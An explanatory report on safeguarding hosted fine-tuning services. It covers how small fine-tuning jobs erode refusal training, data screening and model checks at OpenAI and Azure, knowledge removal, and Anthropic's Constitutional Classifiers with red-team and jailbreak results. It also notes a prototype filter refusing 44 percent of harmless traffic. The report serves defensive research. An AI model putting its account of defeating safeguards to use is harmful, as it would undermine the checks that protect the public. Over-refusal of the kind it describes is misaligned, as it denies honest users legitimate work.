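# Guarding hosted fine-tuning: classifier gates or removal of hazardous knowledge

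## What hosted fine-tuning is and the two ways to guard it

Fine-tuning means further training a finished AI model on a small, purpose-made set of examples. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns from an enormous body of text in a stage called pretraining. This training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights again so that the model, for example, writes in a company's house style or answers questions about protein function more reliably.

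Many developers keep their weights private and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send prompts to the developer's computers and get answers back. Some also let customers fine-tune. In hosted fine-tuning, the provider runs the training on the customer's data, keeps the resulting weights and serves the fine-tuned model. The base model is the provider's model before the customer's training, and it has usually had plenty of safety training, although many papers use the term for a model with none. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a Stanford policy brief (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered such customization or had announced plans for it.

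The safety problem arises because the provider lets someone else change the model after testing it and training it to decline dangerous requests.

### From the uploaded file to the customized model

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the guide to a platform the company is now winding down, describes the steps for fine-tuning a model. The customer writes a file of example pairs, each with a prompt and the answer the model should give. The file needs at least ten pairs, and OpenAI advises starting with 50. The customer uploads it and creates a job by naming a base model, the file and a training method. OpenAI's computers then do the training, which takes minutes or hours. A sample job in the guide covers 1,700 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and finished about fifteen minutes after it was created. The customer then receives the name of the new model and sends prompts to it in the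 same way as to the base model.

The mathematics is short. Write the customer's file as $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ of prompt and answer, and the base model's weights as $\theta$. Training looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ that makes the customer's answers as probable as possible:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p\,(y_i \mid x_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

This formula has no term for safety, so nothing in it preserves the model's tendency to refuse certain requests if training changes the weights that tendency depends on. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), a study of monitors for such services, gives this as the reason customization can weaken safeguards even when nobody intends it.

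The change $\Delta\theta$ may change every weight, or it may be an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the provider trains while leaving the original ones unchanged. LoRA is the best-known adapter method. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts both as fine-tuning. In either case, the customer of a hosted service never holds the weights. The provider trains the model in its own private environment and returns only a new address to query, as *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes.

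In ordinary API use, by contrast, the customer can only send prompts. A clever prompt may still get round a safeguard, but the model's weights remain the ones the provider tested.

Open weights, which anyone can download, are the other extreme. Their holder trains and runs the model on private machines, so the developer can't screen the training file, keep a filter switched on, or limit how long the training goes on. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defenses meant to make open models resist harmful fine-tuning by letting the training continue for three passes through the data. In all 72 runs, the defended model ended up more harmful than at its release. One defense did keep harmfulness low on one of the four models, and in some runs the model lost some general ability as its harmful behavior returned, but overall the defenses delayed that behavior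 rather than preventing it.

Hosted fine-tuning lies between the two. The customer can change the weights, but only by sending data through the provider. Henderson and colleagues argued that a closed model with a fine-tuning API is close in risk to an open one. They also acknowledged that closed models might be easier to defend, though this may require letting companies inspect all customer data. Every defense that is available to a provider but not to the releaser of an open model depends on that possibility.

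### Eliciting knowledge and teaching it

Fine-tuning can elicit (bring out) knowledge the model already has, or teach it knowledge it lacks. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether training only makes behavior within the model's reach more reliable or extends that reach. Neither an improved test score nor a test before training shows which has happened. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent capability and an absent one can look identical when one observes only the model's behavior. For example, a model that refuses every question about a dangerous pathogen and a model that knows nothing about it may get the same score, yet respond very differently to training on a customer's file.

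Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied what happens to old knowledge inside small models when fine-tuning suppresses it. They used artificial tasks so that they would know exactly which abilities a model had. One model learned in pretraining to count how often various letters occur in a string, and fine-tuning then retrained it to count only the letter b. In some versions of the experiment, b always occurred once more than a in the fine-tuning data, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's, as before, and adding one. It tended to do this when it had seen few b's in pretraining. The model kept its old counting mechanism and added a small correction, which Jain and colleagues call a "wrapper". In models that they had fine-tuned gently, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to improve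 accuracy on the original task.

They then tested small models that write children's stories, a task closer to ordinary language. Pretraining taught these models to write plot twists, a first round of fine-tuning suppressed the twists, and a second round trained the models to write them again. The researchers compared them with a model whose pretraining data contained no twists. At the start of the second round, two of the suppressed models and the comparison model all wrote twists in 12 percent of their stories. After 30 training steps, the two suppressed models had reached 44 and 56 percent, against 31 for the comparison model. After 300 steps, they had reached 81 and 69 percent, against 44. By 3,000 steps the comparison model had caught up.

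The model with the hidden ability relearned faster than the other, even though the two behaved the same outwardly. The difference is not huge, but a plot twist is a small thing to learn and the models were tiny.

Donoway and colleagues explain why the difference should grow with the size of what is missing. They measure how many bits of generally useful information a model takes from its training examples, a quantity with the name excess description length:

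$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\, \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*) \,\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's loss on the $i$-th answer just before it trains on that answer, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples of the same kind. The sum measures how much worse the model predicted during training than it does at the end.

Two toy cases show the contrast. In the first, the model already contains $m$ possible ways of responding and has only to find out which one the customer wants. One well-chosen example that fits a single candidate settles the matter, whether there are ten candidates or a thousand. In the second case the task consists of $n$ separate concepts, all new to the model, and it must see an example of each. If the examples arrive at random, the expected number it needs is

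$$n\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}\right) \approx n \ln n,$$

which for 1,000 concepts comes to about 7,500 examples. Donoway and colleagues offer these cases as illustrations, not as descriptions of how real networks learn. The second also has a consequence that a defender should keep in mind: when $n$ is small, the advantage disappears. A single missing fact may take no more examples to teach than a latent habit takes to elicit. The argument protects bodies of knowledge.

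Measurements on real models support this. *Bits That Count* applies the same measure to tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning and finds that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from one example are enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one.

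### Why refusal training is the wrong place to stop

Refusal training makes a model decline harmful requests but leaves its knowledge in place. In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted OpenAI model, on ten examples undid much of its refusal training, costing less than $0.20. The customized model then complied with requests for tasks it had not been trained on, and Henderson and colleagues concluded that the fine-tuning had revealed behavior that was already present. That fits the wrapper account well, although Qi and colleagues did not look inside GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Jain and colleagues had studied only far smaller models. Benign fine-tuning, which uses harmless data with no intent to weaken safeguards, also eroded refusals, but less.

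More refusal training would not fix the underlying problem, because a customer can elicit hazardous knowledge with little fine-tuning as long as it stays in the weights. A provider can instead use classifier gates, which put the safeguard where the customer's training cannot change it, or remove the hazardous knowledge so that the model has none to elicit.

### Where a gate can stand

A classifier gate is a separate classifier that the provider runs to block training data, prompts or answers. The earliest gate, training-data screening, checks the customer's uploaded examples before the job starts and rejects a file with too much flagged content. But the results on benign fine-tuning show that a file with no harmful material, which this screening would not be expected to reject, can still produce a model that refuses less.

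The provider can therefore also ask the finished model test questions before releasing it, and withhold it if the answers are bad. This checks the outcome of the training rather than its cause, but it can miss problems that the questions don't cover.

Once the model is in service, gates can check both prompts and answers. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* distinguishes trusted monitoring, in which an unmodified model checks this traffic, from untrusted monitoring, in which the fine-tuned model checks its own inputs. Untrusted monitoring is weaker because the customer's data helped shape the model doing the checking.

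A gate can also use internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it turns a prompt into an answer. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers instead of the text. It can use information that doesn't appear in the text, but it is less independent of the customer's training than a text classifier is. That training changes the model whose activations the probe reads, so a probe that worked on the base model has to be tested again on the customized one.

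Providers can also mix safety examples into the customer's training data. This repeats refusal training and puts the safeguard back in the model's weights, so it is not a gate.

All gates miss some harmful items and flag some harmless ones. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that a classifier flags. Even at a rate of 1 percent, a customer who sends 100,000 harmless prompts loses 1,000 of them.

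### Two ways to remove knowledge

Knowledge removal covers any method meant to leave a model without hazardous knowledge. One such method, pretraining filtering, deletes text on a hazardous subject from the training data before the model is first trained. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes filtering as an intuitive countermeasure that minimizes exposure to unsafe data so that the model never learns the harmful capability. Filtering can't help with a model that has already been trained.

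Unlearning alters a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge, though the knowledge may remain in the model. The story models of Jain and colleagues also stopped writing most of their twists but kept the ability to write them. If an unlearning method only adds another wrapper that hides the knowledge, the customer's file again only has to elicit it, and the method is just a more elaborate form of refusal training. Experiments are needed to tell whether existing methods do better.

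The experiments measure relearning, the return of removed knowledge through later fine-tuning. Tamper resistance is the amount of fine-tuning a safeguard withstands before the removed capability returns, and researchers count it in examples, training steps or tokens. They often test proxy knowledge, which is harmless but close to a hazardous subject, instead of the hazardous knowledge. This is sensible, but they must then infer that the results also hold for the hazardous knowledge.

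The same degree of tamper resistance is more useful to the provider of a hosted model than to a developer who releases open weights. Anyone who has the weights can keep training until the safeguard fails. A hosted customer has to upload the text needed to defeat it, and text that teaches a hazardous subject must contain that subject in some form, so a classifier has something to detect. In principle, then, knowledge removal and classifier gates can support each other.

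The same four questions apply to every defense of either kind:

- What does it rely on? A gate relies on a classifier that recognizes harm and on traffic that passes through the provider. Removal relies on the knowledge being truly absent.
- Does it survive customization? A result on the base model does not answer this.
- How much data defeats it? Ten examples and ten million tokens are different kinds of obstacle, particularly when the provider can read the file.
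- What does it cost honest customers? They may pay in blocked jobs and answers, in privacy, or in a model that knows less about the legitimate science next to the hazardous subject.

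## Checks at hosted fine-tuning services, and OpenAI's closure of its own

OpenAI checks a fine-tuning job before training, after training, and while the customized model is in use. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025), a study of ways to audit such jobs, lists these three kinds of check as the existing defenses. OpenAI's customer guides describe part of each check, and error messages and job logs that developers have posted on its forum fill in some of the rest. OpenAI does not publish the thresholds that determine how strict the checks are. It is closing the service, and no customer will be able to start a new job from 6 January 2027.

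### Screening the uploaded file

OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023. According to its *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, all training data passed through the Moderation API, a free classifier that any developer can use to check a text, and a moderation system that ran on GPT-4. OpenAI said the screening was meant to preserve the default model's safety features.

OpenAI's recent guide to one of its training methods, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, requires the training file to pass an "automated screening process" but does not name the classifiers, so it is unclear whether the two systems from 2023 are still in use. Screening begins when the customer starts a job, not when they upload the file. Large files take longer, and a file that has passed once can be used in further jobs without delay. OpenAI also screens the test file, which the customer supplies to measure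 the model's progress.

A customer whose file fails gets an error message. One that a developer posted in the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked* in October 2025 gives two possible grounds. Either the file has "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", or it is an attempt to create model outputs that violate them. The second ground seems to concern what the file as a whole would teach, so it could apply even when no single example breaks a rule. The message doesn't specify how many examples are too many, whether the limit is a number or a share, or how OpenAI recognizes an attempt.

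It is easy to see why OpenAI would tolerate some flagged examples. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags each harmless example with probability $f$, and that its errors are independent. A file of $n$ harmless examples then gets at least one flag with probability

$$1 - (1 - f)^n.$$

OpenAI's guides give no false-positive rate. Assuming a rate of 1 percent, the formula gives a harmless file of 50 examples, the size OpenAI recommends as a start, about a 40 percent chance of at least one flag. For a harmless file of 1,000 examples, a flag is nearly certain. A provider that rejected every file with a single flag would therefore turn away most honest customers with large files. But accepting files with some flags would also let a few harmful examples through, and Qi and colleagues needed only ten to undermine a model's safety training.

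A classifier's errors are unlikely to be independent. If it mistakes one medical example for forbidden content, it will probably make the same mistake on the next. Even if the average rate of false flags is low, they would then concentrate in the files of customers who work in medicine, law or politics, while a customer uploading recipes might never see one.

### Testing the finished model

Benign fine-tuning can weaken refusals too, so OpenAI also tests the fine-tuned model. Its guides list 13 categories for this test: threatening harassment, hate, threatening hate, illicit acts, instructions for self-harm, intent to self-harm, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, violence, propaganda, sensitive data, highly sensitive data, and "advice", meaning any guidance that violates OpenAI's policies.

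Each category has what OpenAI calls a "predefined pass threshold". If too many of the evaluated examples in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and sends the customer a message that names the category. OpenAI suggests that the customer use this information to decide what to retrain, and look for ideas about additional training data in its Model Spec, the public rules for how its models should behave. The guides do not give the thresholds, the test prompts, or the number of prompts per category.

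None of the 13 categories names biological or chemical weapons. "Illicit" comes closest, and OpenAI's example for it is "how to shoplift". OpenAI may well ask about weapons under that heading or under "advice", but nobody can tell from the guide. A pass in all 13 categories is therefore hard to interpret for a provider worried about hazardous knowledge.

A job log that a developer posted in May 2026, in the thread *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, shows the order of events. The service validated the training file, queued the job, trained the model and created the customized version. It then began to evaluate the model against OpenAI's usage policies, so the result determines whether the customer may use a model that already exists. The log has no separate entry for screening the file. Screening may be part of the validation, which took less than two seconds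 in this job, or the file may have passed screening in one of the developer's earlier jobs.

Judging only by its name, the refusals_v3 evaluation appears to test whether the customized model still declines harmful requests. If so, it measures how well refusal training has survived fine-tuning rather than what the model knows.

*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* also warns that a file and a finished model can both look harmless in checks like these even when the model has a hidden dangerous capability. One response is to use auditing agents, which are AI systems that investigate a whole fine-tuning job before release.

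The test of the finished model matters more in reinforcement fine-tuning than in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, where a classifier can read the answers in the customer's file before training. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, a program that scores the model's own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The file may contain reference answers for the grader, but the model produces the answers it learns from during the job, after the file has been screened. Customers can also pause a job and use the unfinished model, which OpenAI puts through its normal safety screening too.

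In the same guide, OpenAI tells customers that the model must already have some success at the task, because reinforcement fine-tuning cannot improve a model with a success rate of zero. The method elicits existing abilities and does little to create new ones. A customer would have to use supervised examples to teach a model knowledge that had been fully removed, and experiments on relearning have measured how much text that takes. But if removal leaves a model able to answer even one dangerous question in a hundred, reinforcement fine-tuning could raise that rate.

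### Moderation of the model in use

OpenAI's documentation is least detailed on what happens after release. *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (OpenAI, August 2024) announced that the company continuously ran automated safety evaluations on fine-tuned models and monitored usage to make sure applications followed its policies. By that account, a model that passes at release can still fail later.

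Developers can also filter prompts and answers themselves. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the Moderation API, but developers may build their own filter instead. A malicious customer would use neither, so this option protects the public from honest developers' mistakes and from the users of their applications. OpenAI separately lists safeguards it applies itself: safety classifiers, cybersecurity checks and monitoring for misalignment.

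OpenAI's own classifiers probably cover fine-tuned models, since customers query them in the same way as its other models. The 2024 announcement does not make clear whether the classifiers block a harmful answer before it reaches the customer or lead to action against the account afterwards. The difference is small for spam or harassment, because banning the account stops it, but a ban comes too late for instructions that a person needs to read only once. Filters that can stop an answer, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, exist for this reason.

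### What the checks cost honest customers

The available evidence on wrongful rejections consists of anecdotal complaints on developer forums. These can show what kinds of problems occur but not how often, because customers whose jobs go smoothly have little reason to post. Outsiders also cannot inspect the rejected files to check whether they were as harmless as their owners believed.

In December 2023, a developer in healthcare described a typical case in the thread *Fine-tuning flagged Moderation Policy customization*. The developer wanted to train a model on scientific papers. The service flagged multiple lines of the file, including some with names or Google search results, but the public Moderation API passed the same lines. Another developer had the same experience, often with examples that only mentioned a celebrity. A third suggested that personal data might be the cause, since OpenAI's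 terms restrict its use and require a special agreement for protected health information.

The complaint recurs in later threads. In August 2025, a developer wrote in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* that they had run every example through the public classifier, which flagged hardly any. The developer asked whether the fine-tuning service applies a stricter standard or adds up the risk over the whole file, and nobody from OpenAI answered in the thread. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a developer reported that no entry exceeded a flagging threshold as low as 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer also reported that the same file had passed on GPT-3.5 but failed on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models. If that is accurate, the screening may depend on the base model.

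Differences in coverage may explain part of the puzzle. The public classifier and the test of finished models each have 13 categories, but they share only nine. OpenAI's developer documentation for the classifier lists no category for advice, propaganda, sensitive data or highly sensitive data. If the screening of files also covers these subjects, a file can pass the public classifier and still fail the screening.

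Several complaints fit this reading. Names in a healthcare file could count as sensitive data. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a developer had to cut a file from 120 lines to 15 before OpenAI accepted it. The developer removed some of the lines by hand because they mentioned politics, which a check for propaganda might catch. In *Model Tuning API restricts content with no appeal*, the blocked file was for a personal therapy assistant, and therapy consists largely of advice. The reading is still a guess, because OpenAI documents the 13 categories only for the finished model, and the healthcare complaint is years older than the current guide.

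The public classifier also makes a fair number of errors within its own categories. OpenAI measures its accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, recall is the share of harmful texts that are flagged, and a perfect classifier scores 1. On text, the score is 0.950 for sexual content, but 0.747 for illicit acts and 0.673 for instructions for self-harm. These scores allow only a rough comparison between categories, because they also depend on how common each kind of harm is in the test data. Still, with scores like the last two, a provider who wants to catch nearly all harmful examples must accept many false flags. Instructions for dangerous acts are also closer to this report's subject than sexual content is.

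The test of the finished model has also crashed or given different results for repeated jobs. In October 2025 several developers reported in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* that their training had finished but the evaluation had crashed, so they could not use the result. A reply in the thread said OpenAI had rolled out a fix, but a developer then reported that the error persisted. The job in the log from May 2026 failed in the same way after three attempts. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer repeated an old job with the same data, random seed and settings. The first model had passed, but the second failed. A reply again pointed to an OpenAI update that would prevent the problem. These failures may matter as much to a business as a wrongful rejection, because it can lose access to a working process when a check changes or stops working, and nothing in its own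 data will explain why.

Screening also raises a privacy concern. Although OpenAI promises customers that they own their data and that it will not train other models on it, a screen still has to read every example. That probably matters little to a company that wants answers in its house style, but a hospital may not be free to upload its records at all.

### The closure

OpenAI's deprecations page, which announces the retirement of models and features, gives a timeline for closing self-serve fine-tuning, the service customers can use without a special agreement. The October row comes from an earlier edition of the page, OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

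| Date | What ends |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | New jobs for organizations that had never fine-tuned a model |
| 2 July 2026 | New jobs for organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 23 October 2026 | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini |
| 6 January 2027 | New jobs for all remaining customers |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, together with their fine-tuned versions |

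The last two dates are eight days apart. In May, OpenAI had told customers that their fine-tuned models would keep running until it retired the base models, and the main GPT-4.1 models had no shutdown date then. In the thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer worried about having wasted money on a customized GPT-4.1 mini, and another expected six months' notice before any shutdown. OpenAI gave notice on 14 October, three months before the shutdown. It promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. There is no reason on the page for the shorter notice, so the short notice is not evidence of a safety concern. Some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep a model running longer.

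The deprecations page gives no reason for closing the service either, but OpenAI gave its reasons in an email to developers, which Sawers (2026) quotes in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. OpenAI wrote that newer base models such as GPT-5.5 are "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models", that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and that it was seeing "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". These reasons are commercial, and none of the passages Sawers quotes concerns safety. Sawers writes for Tessl, which sells tools for working with coding agents and so has an interest in persuading customers to stop retraining models, but the quoted words are OpenAI's own. A developer in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money.

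OpenAI also did not offer fine-tuning for its newer models, as far as its documentation shows. Before the closure, it listed the GPT-4.1 family for supervised fine-tuning and only o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. Sawers reports that OpenAI confirmed it would add no new models while winding the platform down. Self-serve customers therefore almost certainly could never fine-tune GPT-5 or any later model. OpenAI may still have made private arrangements with selected customers that its public guides don't mention.

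This limits what one can learn from OpenAI's experience. The newest models its self-serve checks guarded date from April 2025. Even a perfect safety record with those models would be weak evidence that the same checks are good enough for a model with much more dangerous knowledge.

### What other providers offer

Microsoft lets customers fine-tune some of the same OpenAI models on its cloud, Azure, through a service now called Microsoft Foundry. In May 2026 it listed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions for supervised fine-tuning, along with models from Meta's Llama family, Microsoft's Phi family and Mistral, and a Japanese model, Tsuzumi. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, the service uses LoRA, the adapter method. OpenAI's timetable covers only its own API, so it does not determine how long Microsoft will keep offering the OpenAI models.

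Microsoft checks fine-tuning jobs at two of the same points as OpenAI. It announced automated evaluations of both training data and fine-tuned models in May 2024, when it opened GPT-4 to fine-tuning in a public preview (AliciaFrame, 2024). According to Microsoft's documentation from March 2025, Azure evaluates the training data during import. If it detects harmful content above a specified severity level, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which kinds of harm it found and doesn't charge for the job. After training, Azure tests the model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

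Microsoft's stated rule for training data depends on how severe the content is, while OpenAI's error message refers to how many examples break the rules. A large file with one very harmful example should therefore fail on Azure but might pass at OpenAI, and a file full of mildly objectionable examples might pass on Azure but fail at OpenAI. Neither company's published description is exact enough to confirm this.

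Honest customers have run into similar trouble on Azure. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, described a GPT-4o fine-tuning job that failed the check for violence although OpenAI's Moderation API had not flagged the data. This too is one developer's account, but it suggests that developers test their data with the public classifier first, and that this classifier does not reproduce the checks run by Microsoft or OpenAI.

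The evidence on how Azure checks the model in use is weaker. A developer in the 2023 healthcare thread wrote that Microsoft runs all outputs of its generative models through a content filter, and that a customer needs an exemption to turn it off. Another mentioned a request form for modified filtering, and a third complained that Microsoft usually doesn't respond to such requests. If this is still the practice, it would be safer than an optional filter, though its value depends on whom Microsoft exempts.

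A customer could have OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fine-tuned under either OpenAI's checks or Microsoft's. Because customers can choose the service with weaker checks, a model sold at two services is only as safe as the laxer one makes it. A gate works only at the service that runs it, but if the developer removes hazardous knowledge from the model before handing it to a cloud company, the protection stays with the model at any service.

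Microsoft charges by the token to fine-tune the open-weight models on its list, such as Llama, much as it does for OpenAI's models. Its checks have another limit here, because a customer who fails them can download the same model and train it elsewhere.

Sawers names two other services that still offered managed fine-tuning to business customers in May 2026, Google's Vertex AI for Gemini models and Amazon Bedrock for Anthropic's Claude. His article does not cover any checks they may have, so how strictly they screen data, test finished models and filter answers remains an open question here, as it does for Tinker, the fine-tuning service of Thinking Machines. Sawers also points out that customers can still apply LoRA and similar methods to open models themselves. Former OpenAI customers who do so are no longer subject to any provider's checks, while those who follow OpenAI's advice to rely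 on prompts still are.

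## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and what fine-tuning changes for them

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the design and test results of its Constitutional Classifiers. The classifiers block information that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic developed and tested them on models that customers could not fine-tune, so the results show how strong this kind of gate can be before a model is fine-tuned.

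### From a written list to a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filter should allow and what it should block. For example, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. Without the allowed content in the list, the filter blocks too many harmless questions.

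A language model without safety training then writes prompts for every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). They also add harmless text from contractors. If a new threat appears, they can change the list and generate new training data without waiting for real cases.

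The 2025 system uses this data to train two language models as classifiers. One checks the prompt, and the other checks the answer as it streams to the user. After each token, the second classifier estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold.

Write $s_t$ for the estimate after token $t$, and $y$ for the label of the complete answer, which is 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not. Training minimizes

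$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{BCE}(y,\, p_t), \qquad p_t = (1-\omega)\,s_t + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} s_\tau .$$

BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as $p_t$ moves away from the correct label. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which acts as a regularizer. As $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, the penalty shifts from scoring each estimate separately, which keeps training stable, to scoring the highest estimate so far, because the system can't reverse a decision to cut off an answer.

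### What counts as a universal jailbreak

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting strategy that reliably defeats the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a domain and yields detailed, specific harmful information. To count in their test, a strategy had to draw answers to all ten questions in a fixed set, each with at least half the detail of an answer from a model without safeguards, as graded by another language model. A system can therefore resist every universal jailbreak and still provide some harmful information.

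The researchers chose this standard because they expect a non-expert to need help with many steps. If an attacker gets a detailed answer at each step with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at all $N$ steps is $p^N$. The researchers illustrate this with a $p$ of 60 percent, based on the most successful participant in their test, which gives a chance of about 0.6 percent over ten steps. The argument is much weaker if the attacker needs help with only one or two steps, and Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that its protection is lower where a little guidance is enough.

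For the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and offered rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 actively took part. They spent roughly 4,720 hours on it by the central estimate, and more than 3,000 by a cautious one. None of their 113 reports contained a universal jailbreak, although nine contained adequate answers to more than six of the ten questions.

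But the prototype they attacked also refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, which raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7 percent more computation. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86 percent to below 5 percent. When they applied the same improvements to the broader list from the first test, the refusal rate was about 1.74 percent, so the refusal rate depends a good deal on how much the list forbids.

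The system did worse in a public challenge in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Four got answers to all eight, and Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak. Participants got feedback from an automatic grader on whether each answer was good enough, an advantage a real attacker would lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the week-long challenge, but in ordinary service it could have fixed them.

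### The 2026 version

The 2025 system scored prompts and answers separately, but an answer can look harmless without its prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt as the model generates it. The exchange classifier made successful attacks rarer but used 50 percent more compute than the older pair.

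Anthropic reduced the compute its classifiers need by arranging them in a cascade. A lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better one that uses more compute. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

In the final version an activation probe does the cheap screening. The guarded model has to compute its activations anyway, so reading them costs almost nothing. At each token the probe calculates

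$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + b),$$

where $a_t$ is the list of activations from all the model's layers, $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. For an open model with 27 billion weights, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion.

The labels used to train the probe apply to whole exchanges, which is a problem because two answers may open with the same harmless sentence and only one become harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50 percent on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the raw scores over 16 tokens and give more weight in training to the places where the average is high. The probe can then score the opening as harmless without a penalty, while a single confident false alarm incurs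 a large penalty.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the text classifier, and the final decision combines the two scores, with 55 percent of the weight on the probe. On real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5 percent of exchanges. The probe and the text classifier work better together than either does alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. In the table, a "serious attack" is one that drew answers to more than five of the eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Costs are relative to those of the older pair of classifiers.

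| System | Serious attacks found | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system needs about a fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1 percent to the computing power needed to run a large Claude model.

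The evidence on robustness is weaker than the number of attempts suggests, because serious attacks were so rare. In 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours, red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) found one serious attack on the final system and no universal jailbreak, which here means an attack that gets answers to all eight questions. If the final system were no better than the oldest one, that many attempts should have produced about 3.7 serious attacks. Assuming the attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12 percent chance of seeing one or none. The final system is probably better than the oldest, but there is too little data to rank it against the two in between. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the reward program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

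The 0.05 percent refusal rate comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system ran in a shadow deployment, which normally means it scores real queries without acting on them. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this rate with the 0.38 percent rate from 2025. But their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073 percent of queries, so most of the drop must come from something other than the new architecture.

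### Keeping the gate attached

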